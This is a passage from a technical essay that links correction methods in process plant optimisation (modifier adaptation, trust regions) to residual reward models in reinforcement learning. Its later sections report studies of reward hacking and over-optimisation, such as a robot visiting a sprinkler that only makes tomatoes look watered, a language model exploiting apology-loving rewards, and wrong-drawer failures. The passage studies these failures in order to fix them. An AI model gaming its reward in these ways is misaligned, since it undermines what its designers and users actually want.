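3. Write the hull as a set of linear inequalities, $A_h u_h \le b_h$, where $u_h$ holds the inputs of that learned part.
4. Search for the best plant settings subject to the hybrid's equations, the plant's ordinary limits and the inequalities for every learned part.

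As with the stirred tank, the plant's settings can still move well beyond the recorded ones. Kahrs and Marquardt showed this on a simulated plant that makes ethylene glycol. Three networks estimated reaction rates from the concentrations in the reactor, and known equations described the rest. The training data were 50 noisy measurements around the usual operating point, all with the separator at 335 kelvin.

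The first search raised the yield from 42.8 to 47.7 per cent. It set the separator to 350 kelvin and cut the feed by more than a quarter, which put the process far from any measured operating point. Kahrs and Marquardt then added measurements near the new point, updated the hybrid and searched again, which raised the yield to 55.2 per cent. The procedure repeats until the best point no longer lies on the edge of the validity domain.

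The hybrid model guided this search well, but the conditions were favourable. The method assumes that the known equations and their connections to the networks are correct, and in this simulation only the reaction rates were uncertain. Because a convex hull can contain large gaps with no data, Kahrs and Marquardt also calculate a confidence interval for the prediction, which was ±0.52 percentage points for the first optimum. Neither check would necessarily have detected the wrong optima in the vinyl acetate plant, where the data covered the search region and the fits agreed closely.

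In the worked example, the validity domain runs from 0 to 2. The search stops at $x = 2$, where the predicted and true profits are both 2.8, or 84 per cent of the maximum. Because this point is on the edge of the domain, the engineer would measure slightly beyond it and search again.

### Correcting the value and slope at the current setting

**Modifier adaptation** allows the search to leave the existing data but takes new measurements after every move. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, review the method. It leaves the model $f$ and its parameters unchanged. At step $k$, the plant runs at the setting $x_k$ while the engineer measures the true profit $\zeta(x_k)$ and estimates its slope $\zeta'(x_k)$. The corrected model is

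$$m_k(x) = f(x) + p_k + q_k\,(x - x_k)$$

$$p_k = \zeta(x_k) - f(x_k), \qquad q_k = \zeta'(x_k) - f'(x_k)$$

The modifiers $p_k$ and $q_k$ make the model agree with the plant in value and slope at $x_k$. With several settings, $q_k$ contains one slope difference for each. Limits that depend on the plant's behaviour, such as a minimum purity, get corrections of the same kind. A computer then finds the setting $x^*$ that maximises the corrected model, and the plant moves all or part of the way there:

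$$x_{k+1} = x_k + K\,(x^* - x_k), \qquad 0 < K \le 1$$

The engineer measures again at the new setting and repeats the procedure.

If the settings stop changing, they satisfy the real plant's conditions for an optimum even though the model is still wrong. The slope of the corrected model at the current setting is

$$m_k'(x_k) = f'(x_k) + \zeta'(x_k) - f'(x_k) = \zeta'(x_k)$$

Once the procedure settles, $x_k$ is also the maximum of the corrected model. If no limit restricts it, the corrected model's slope there is zero, so the plant's true slope is zero too. If there are limits, the corrected model also matches the value and slope of each real limit at $x_k$. Therefore $x_k$ satisfies the real limits, and to first order no small permitted change would raise the profit. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimum normally has to satisfy.

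Suppose the engineer in the worked example has the model $2x - 0.2x^2$. Maximizing this model without correction gives $x = 5$, where the true profit is only 2.5. With modifier adaptation and $K = 1$, $x$ moves from 2 to 4, 3, 3.5 and 3.25, approaching the true optimum of 3.33. The model's curvature remains wrong throughout, but this affects only the path and speed of convergence.

A less curved model, $2x - 0.1x^2$, overshoots so far that the plant eventually jumps between 0 and 10. Moving only halfway each time, with $K = 0.5$, restores the sequence 4, 3, 3.5 and 3.25. The baseline $2x$ has no curvature, so the corrected model is always a straight line, with its maximum at one of the limits.

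This scheme works only if the corrected model can have a maximum at the plant's true optimum. Marchetti and colleagues note that a model whose profit curves downwards everywhere always meets this condition. (They minimise a cost, so their models curve upwards.) Adding a learned part can make a model fail this condition. One of Dake and colleagues' hybrids had an optimum in a region that curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They say modifier adaptation would fail to converge there. A crude model with the right curvature can be more useful for this purpose than a hybrid that predicts better.

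### Trust regions

A **trust region** limits each move to a radius around the current setting. The engineer tries the best setting $\hat x$ within it and compares the actual gain with the predicted one:

$$\rho = \frac{\zeta(\hat x) - \zeta(x_k)}{m_k(\hat x) - m_k(x_k)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the corrected model was accurate over that distance. If the ratio is low, the engineer returns the plant to its previous setting and shrinks the radius, and if it is high, the engineer can increase the radius. The next table shows this procedure on the worked example with the straight baseline $2x$. The radius starts at 1. When the ratio is below 0.2, the engineer rejects the move and halves the radius.

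| Current $x$ | Radius | Trial $x$ | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Accept |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | Accept |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.05 | −0.025 | Reject |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.025 | 0.006 | Accept |

The search now ends near the true optimum, even though it uses the same baseline as the earlier searches that ended at $x = 10$. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (2013) shows that, for problems without constraints, basic modifier adaptation is a simplified trust-region method, and uses existing trust-region theory to design a version that is guaranteed to converge under suitable conditions. Such proofs assume that the slopes are accurate enough and guarantee only that the true slope approaches zero. If the plant had a second, higher peak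 at $x = 8$, the procedure in the table would never find it.

### Learning the mismatch with a Gaussian process

Modifier adaptation in its basic form uses a straight-line correction that is exact only at the current setting. del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, instead fit a Gaussian process to the differences between plant and model at all the settings measured so far. This makes the corrected model a parallel hybrid, and the fit supplies slopes and curvature without separate estimates. One version of their method maximises the following quantity within a trust region:

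$$f(x) + g(x) + \beta\, s(x)$$

Here $g$ is the learned correction, $s$ is its uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain settings. In a one-off search, the last term would increase the disappointment that Smith and Winkler describe. It is useful here because each chosen setting is measured on the plant straight away, which soon corrects an error that makes a setting look too good, and the trust region limits the harm such an error can do in the meantime. On a small test problem with noisy measurements, some runs without such a term got stuck at poor settings.

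Their largest test was a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment over 240 hours. The aim was to optimize 12 settings, which were the light and the nitrate supply in each of several stages. The baseline physics model left out the fact that too much light slows growth. Starting from 13 batches, all eight runs with this baseline came close to the optimum within 25 to 40 further batches. Without the baseline, some runs succeeded after 20 batches, but others were still far from the optimum after 50. A physics model with a known flaw therefore made the search much more reliable than learning alone. But running 25 to 40 ten-day batches one after another would take a plant 250 to 400 days.

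### The cost of fresh measurements

The basic method needs even more measurements because no instrument measures a slope directly. Engineers usually estimate it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the results, so a plant with 12 settings needs at least 13 operating points for each full estimate, although earlier points can sometimes be reused. They normally have to wait for the plant to settle after every change. Estimating the slope in only a few important directions reduces the work, but the result is then optimal only in those directions. Marchetti and colleagues report that this approach succeeded on a power-generating kite.

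Measurement noise limits the accuracy of the slopes. In the worked example, suppose each profit measurement can be wrong by up to 0.01, and the engineer estimates the slope from two settings a distance $h$ apart. The noise contributes an error of up to $0.02/h$, and the curve's bend contributes $0.3h$. Their sum is smallest at $h = 0.26$, where the slope can still be wrong by 0.15. This would shift the settling point by about 0.26 but reduce profit by only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat at its peak. Near a safety limit, an error of the same size could matter much more. The plant can also break its limits on the way to the optimum, since the guarantee covers only the point where it settles.

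The measurements must also come from the conditions in which the plant will run. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide, and chose its settings using a neural network with no physics. When the feed's carbon dioxide content rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the methane's purity fell from 92.3 to 76.9 per cent. The network had no input for the feed's composition, so no search on it could have allowed for the change. After the network was retrained on 43 new samples near the current settings, the next search found settings that met all the limits, with a purity of 90.3 per cent.

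In another test, the material that captures the carbon dioxide gradually lost capacity. Retraining on samples spread over the remaining range of capacity led to settings that broke the limits. Retraining on samples taken at the final capacity kept the purity above 92.4 per cent once the plant had adjusted. Rebello and colleagues could generate those samples because their plant was a simulation. On a real plant, the engineer would have to wait for the material to age or rely on a physics model of the ageing.

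## What the record implies for corrections to proxy rewards

Searching a corrected plant model for the most profitable operating conditions tends to lead to conditions where the model overestimates profit. Reinforcement learning involves the same kind of search, because training keeps changing the agent's behaviour to raise its reward. The lessons from physical models are therefore relevant to residual reward models, but each needs checking, because a residual reward model starts from a proxy reward instead of physical laws and learns its correction from comparisons instead of measurements.

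### What comparisons determine

In a residual reward model $R = P + g$, with $P$ the proxy reward and $g$ the learned correction, the labels are people's choices between two clips of behaviour. The **Bradley–Terry formula** converts rewards into the probability of each choice:

$$\Pr(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2)]}}$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the rewards over the steps of clip $\sigma$. If the two totals are equal, each clip has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one total is higher by 2, that clip's chance rises to 88 per cent. Training keeps $P$ fixed and adjusts $g$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

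Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish two rewards that differ by a constant at every step, because only the difference between the clips' totals matters. The constant is harmless if every episode lasts the same time, but not if the agent can end one early. Suppose a robot should lose 0.1 per step until it finishes a task. If the learned reward is 0.2 higher at every step, the robot gains 0.1 per step and earns most by never finishing.

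Comparisons can also miss reward shaping that adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step $t$, where $s_t$ is the situation at that step and $\Phi$ is any function of the situation. Over a clip, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the value of $\Phi$ at the end minus its value at the start, so two clips that start and end in the same situations gain the same amount. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping (with a discount factor on the first term if later rewards count for less) doesn't change which behaviour is best, though it can change how quickly the agent learns.

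Unlabelled behaviour is a bigger problem, because $g$ can take any value there even with $P$ fixed. Similarly, an engineer with perfect data below $x = 4$ could not tell which of two machines they had.

Learning a weight $w$ for the proxy as well as the correction brings back the confounding between physics and correction, because a flexible correction can offset any change in $w$ by adding a multiple of $P$. Fixing the weight at 1 avoids this. However, Cao and colleagues also give the correction network $P$ as an input. The network can then learn a term such as $-2P$, which means the proxy's effective weight is still learned.

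### A correction that reversed its proxy

Cao and colleagues tested their model on eight simulated robot tasks, including pressing a button, opening a door and walking. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. For the manipulation tasks, it compared 50 pairs of clips every 5,000 steps, making 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons in total. The two walking tasks used 500 and 1,000 comparisons.

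The proxy greatly reduced the number of labels needed. When the researchers cut the labels to a tenth, the success rate of PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from preferences, fell below 60 per cent, while residual models with hand-written or language-model proxies stayed at 85 per cent or more. The correction also raised success rates. In a test on two tasks, agents trained on the proxies alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, while the full model reached 100 per cent.

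In another test, the researchers reversed the sign of the proxy, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the button. An agent trained on this proxy alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the correction as well reached 100 per cent success. The reversed proxy supplied most of the total reward at first, but within 50,000 steps the model ranked nearly all pairs of clips correctly, and the correction soon became larger than the proxy. On a door-unlocking task, learning with the reversed proxy was slower than with PEBBLE.

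This result shows how much a correction can repair where there are labels, but the repair could fail elsewhere. Suppose the true reward is $-P$ and the labelled behaviour has proxy values between −0.4 and 0.4. The correction $-2P$ then fits perfectly. The network's output cannot go below −1, so at $P = 3$ the total is at least 2, although the true reward is −3. (Cao and colleagues rescale proxies that vary widely, which makes such extreme values less likely.)

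Their experiments don't test this kind of extrapolation. They collected new labels as the agent learned, and they report no test in which an agent explores new behaviour while the reward stays frozen. They did move trained agents to a real robot arm, where one succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at a task on which PEBBLE's agent always failed, but they had used the reward model only in simulation, before the move.

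### Repairing a proxy that the agent exploits

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied proxies that lead to bad behaviour when an agent optimises them. The reference policy in their comparisons can be as simple as one that imitates a few human drivers. The correction minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

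where $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly $P + g$ predicts the labels, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. The first penalty keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. On the other pairs, the second penalty discourages raising the score of the better run, so training mostly lowers the score of the worse one.

An invented example with four possible behaviours shows why this helps. The reference policy follows B.

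| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 9 |

The agent first chooses A, and the labeller prefers B. If training raises B above 10, the agent will copy the reference policy. If it lowers A below 4, the agent moves to C, which is better than B. The labeller then prefers C to B, which agrees with the proxy's ranking, so the penalty keeps the correction unchanged and the agent never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case in which repair stalls. An agent finds a proxy's overestimates by exploiting them, but it has no such reason to visit behaviour the proxy underrates.

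The method was tested on simulations of motorway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic rules, and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. After two rounds of labels it outperformed every alternative except in the traffic task, where it matched the best one. It also did well with several proxies that underrated good behaviour, though in the tomato task this took more labels.

Cao and colleagues' residual method did poorly in the tomato task. The proxy rewarded the robot for visiting a sprinkler that only made the tomatoes look watered, so the robot went straight there. The labels then covered only the few tomatoes on its route. Refitting raised the reward for those tomatoes, which drew the robot back to the same area.

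Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and used them to train new agents on the three larger tasks, without further labels. The new agents performed almost optimally. When the researchers trained them for longer than during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The longer training is the closest either study comes to testing extrapolation, because it can lead an agent to behaviour that nobody has compared, although the environments did not change.

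### When training continues on a frozen reward

**Over-optimisation** is further training that raises the learned reward while the true quality falls. Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the two grows predictably with the amount of optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Newer models still have this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to counsel patients, using a reward learned from psychologists' preferences. The learned reward rose throughout training, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a story-writing task, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

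Rewards based on written criteria can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a different medical benchmark until about step 240, when it scored 31.2 per cent. Its benchmark score then fell while its score under the training reward kept rising, to 72 per cent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. None of these rewards includes a fixed proxy, so they illustrate how a learned correction can fail but don't show how often $P + g$ would.

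A frozen reward can cause harm even when the agent does only familiar things. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the drawer above it in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

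| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion in the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who tracked only successes would have thought that Robometer was working. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises departures from the initial one:

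$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. As an invented example, let successes make up 20 per cent of runs and score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 15 per cent and 0.7, and other failures 65 per cent and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, successes rise to 41 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 25 per cent. Both replace the low-scoring failures, even though the reward ranks successes highest.

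### Falling back on the proxy

In chemistry, a correction that fades to zero often leaves a usable energy, because the approximate quantum calculation obeys laws that also hold for unfamiliar molecules. A proxy reward is not constrained by comparable laws. If the correction fades to zero on an unlabelled way of blocking the motorway on-ramp, the agent again gets the full proxy reward for high average speed. Falling back on the proxy fails most often in the situations that training leads the agent into, because training favours behaviour with a high proxy reward.

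The undetermined constant can also lead the agent to seek out unfamiliar situations. Suppose the correction is −0.5 on every labelled step, an offset that comparisons between equally long clips cannot reveal. If the correction returns to zero elsewhere, each unfamiliar step earns 0.5 more than a familiar one with the same proxy reward. The penalties of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce this risk by pulling the correction towards zero on runs that the proxy ranks correctly.

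Falling back on the proxy can still work if its errors are mild. For example, the distance from a robot's hand to an object remains a sensible guide over most of a table, even in places that no clip has covered. Whether to fall back should depend on what happens when an agent optimises the proxy alone, which a designer can test in simulation before collecting any labels.

### Wrong proxies hidden by good predictions

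The river models predicted well even when the water in their equations ran backwards. Similarly, the reward model with the reversed button proxy ranked almost all clips correctly although its baseline was exactly wrong. The lesson that accurate predictions don't show the baseline is right applies fully to reward models, because labels, like river flows, can be used to check only the sum of the baseline and the learned correction.

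The baseline is easier to check than in the river models, though, because the proxy is fixed and a designer can compare its size with the correction's, as Cao and colleagues did.

Checking a proxy against preference labels is less informative when the same labels were used to select it. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) has a language model write several reward formulas, keeps the one that agrees with the most preference labels, and then adds a network trained on those labels. The combination succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts across seven manipulation tasks. On a hammering task, the formula alone reached 54 per cent, the network alone 49 per cent and the two together 98 per cent. The two parts clearly help each other during training, but the formula's agreement with the labels is not independent evidence that the formula is right, and an error shared by many labels can enter both parts.

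### Placing the learned part inside the reward

Process engineers got better extrapolation by learning one unknown rate inside a trusted balance equation. Rewards rarely have such an equation, but their structure still matters. In a walking task from Cao and colleagues, the true reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, so a robot that stands still gets a sixth of the maximum. The proxy, written by a language model, adds the terms instead and gives half the maximum for standing still. An additive correction has to cancel that reward before the robot can learn to walk. Learning the speed term inside the product would avoid this problem, but the designer has to know that the terms should be multiplied, and no conservation law guarantees that they should.

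Corrections that restrict the inputs transfer better. In the drawer task, Robometer rewarded moving an object that the instruction did not mention. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each run with all unmentioned objects in their starting positions and scored the new images. Training on these scores raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This correction needed no labels, but it required a way to edit the images and the knowledge that the unmentioned objects should not affect the score.

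### Gates and limits on change

In the climate model, a novelty detector switched off the learned correction in unfamiliar atmospheric conditions, so only the physics model ran. Doing the same in a reward model would leave only the proxy, which the agent may be exploiting. The detector should therefore trigger a safer fallback, such as a low reward, a request for a label or a policy that people already trust.

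A common alternative to correcting the proxy reward is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty limits how far the agent can move from labelled behaviour, as a trust region limits a plant's next setting, but it also holds the agent back when the reference is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in their experiments that repairing the reward worked better than optimising the original proxy under such a penalty, even though they used the true reward to choose the best form of the penalty.

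Neither a detector nor a distance penalty would have reliably caught the wrong-drawer failures. The initial policy already produced them in about one run in seven, so a detector trained on its behaviour would probably have accepted them. The policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the initial policy as those trained on rewards without the fault.

### Testing on behaviour that the reward has produced

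Engineers who withheld whole operating regimes found errors that random splits had missed. The corresponding test for a reward model is to train an agent on it, collect new comparisons of that agent's behaviour and score the reward model on them before refitting it. Withholding comparisons at random from the original labels is a weaker test, because they come from the same behaviour as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the distribution that produced the labels do not guarantee accurate predictions on the one the optimised policy produces.

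The reward model that scores better on fixed data can be the worse one to train with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes generative reward models, which write out their judgements. Versions that reasoned before answering did better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used as training rewards. Learned climate schemes likewise ranked differently in offline and coupled tests.

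Averages can also hide the failure that matters. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. The average was high because most of the other failures were easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend grouping the initial policy's runs by outcome and checking whether any type of failure scores above the runs it could replace. This check made correct predictions in all nine of their studies. In one, they predicted which of three block arrangements would cause trouble, and training on that arrangement raised wrong-block stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. The check works only if someone thinks of the failure beforehand and the initial policy produces it at least occasionally.

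### Whether frequent relabelling is enough

One could object that most of this matters little if people keep labelling what the agent does, because the correction then never has to extrapolate far, and an error that attracts the agent soon shows up in the labels. The successes of Cao and colleagues and of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues support this. So does modifier adaptation, which uses a wrong model to find a real plant's optimum by measuring the plant again after every move.

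*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea on a small language model over four rounds. Each round collected new preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model, and trained the language model on it. A much larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human labellers. With only the first round of labels, long training pushed the true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive over the same range, and the learned and true rewards were much closer together. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best.

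But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Restarting each round from the original language model was most reliable, while a model that had over-optimised often failed to recover if it continued training. The trust-region method avoids a similar problem by returning the plant to its previous setting after a bad move.

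Relabelling also doesn't help with behaviour the agent never tries. In the tomato task, the method of Cao and colleagues received new labels in every round but made no progress. The method that succeeded also collected labels in rounds, but it compared the agent with a reference policy and penalised unnecessary corrections. Which runs people compare can therefore matter more than how often they compare them.

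The guarantee behind modifier adaptation does not carry over either. It depends on measuring the slope with respect to every setting, which is already laborious for a plant with a dozen settings. The drawer robot's policy has 251.7 million adjustable parameters, and comparing two slightly different behaviours gives information about the slope in only one direction.

Making the comparisons would also take considerable labour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 361 simulated comparisons per round in their smallest tasks and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 104 hours to make 6,241.

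Baldo and colleagues automated part of the work. Every five training steps, a language model looks for suspicious habits in high-scoring answers and may write a new penalty. A second model applies the active penalties to every answer:

$$R_t(x,y) = R_{\text{learned}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalised habits in } y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation or prompt and $y$ is the answer. This correction also works by lowering bad behaviour. It raised the final counselling score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the story score from 54.8 to 60.5, though both ended slightly below their peaks. Retraining the reward model on the habits the system had discovered did not prevent over-optimisation. This is evidence against the simplest form of the relabelling view, in which adding each discovered fault to the next training set solves the problem.

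All of these arguments assume that the labels are right. A plant's flow meter works much the same way at a new setting, but a person may misjudge behaviour they have never seen. With a hand-written proxy, Cao and colleagues got 98.8 per cent success on the button task after reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random, but only 46 per cent after reversing 15 per cent. The harm from errors depends on more than their rate, however. In CoRe, a model that interprets video supplied the labels, and training succeeded even though about 23 per cent of the model's definite choices favoured the clip with less progress. Its mistakes may have fallen mostly on pairs of similar quality, where they do less harm than random reversals.

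Labelling errors that lean the same way are more dangerous, because more labels reinforce them. Five volunteers who labelled clips for Cao and colleagues sometimes preferred the run with the lower true reward, since an effective movement can look clumsy. The volunteers may have been right in those cases and the written reward wrong. But if a wrong-drawer failure looks like progress to a hurried labeller, collecting more labels will repeat the mistake. Both Wolf and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated labels based on the true reward, so their studies do not test whether human judgement stays reliable as an agent's behaviour becomes less familiar. Experts can disagree even on ordinary material. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model answers with a shared scoring guide.
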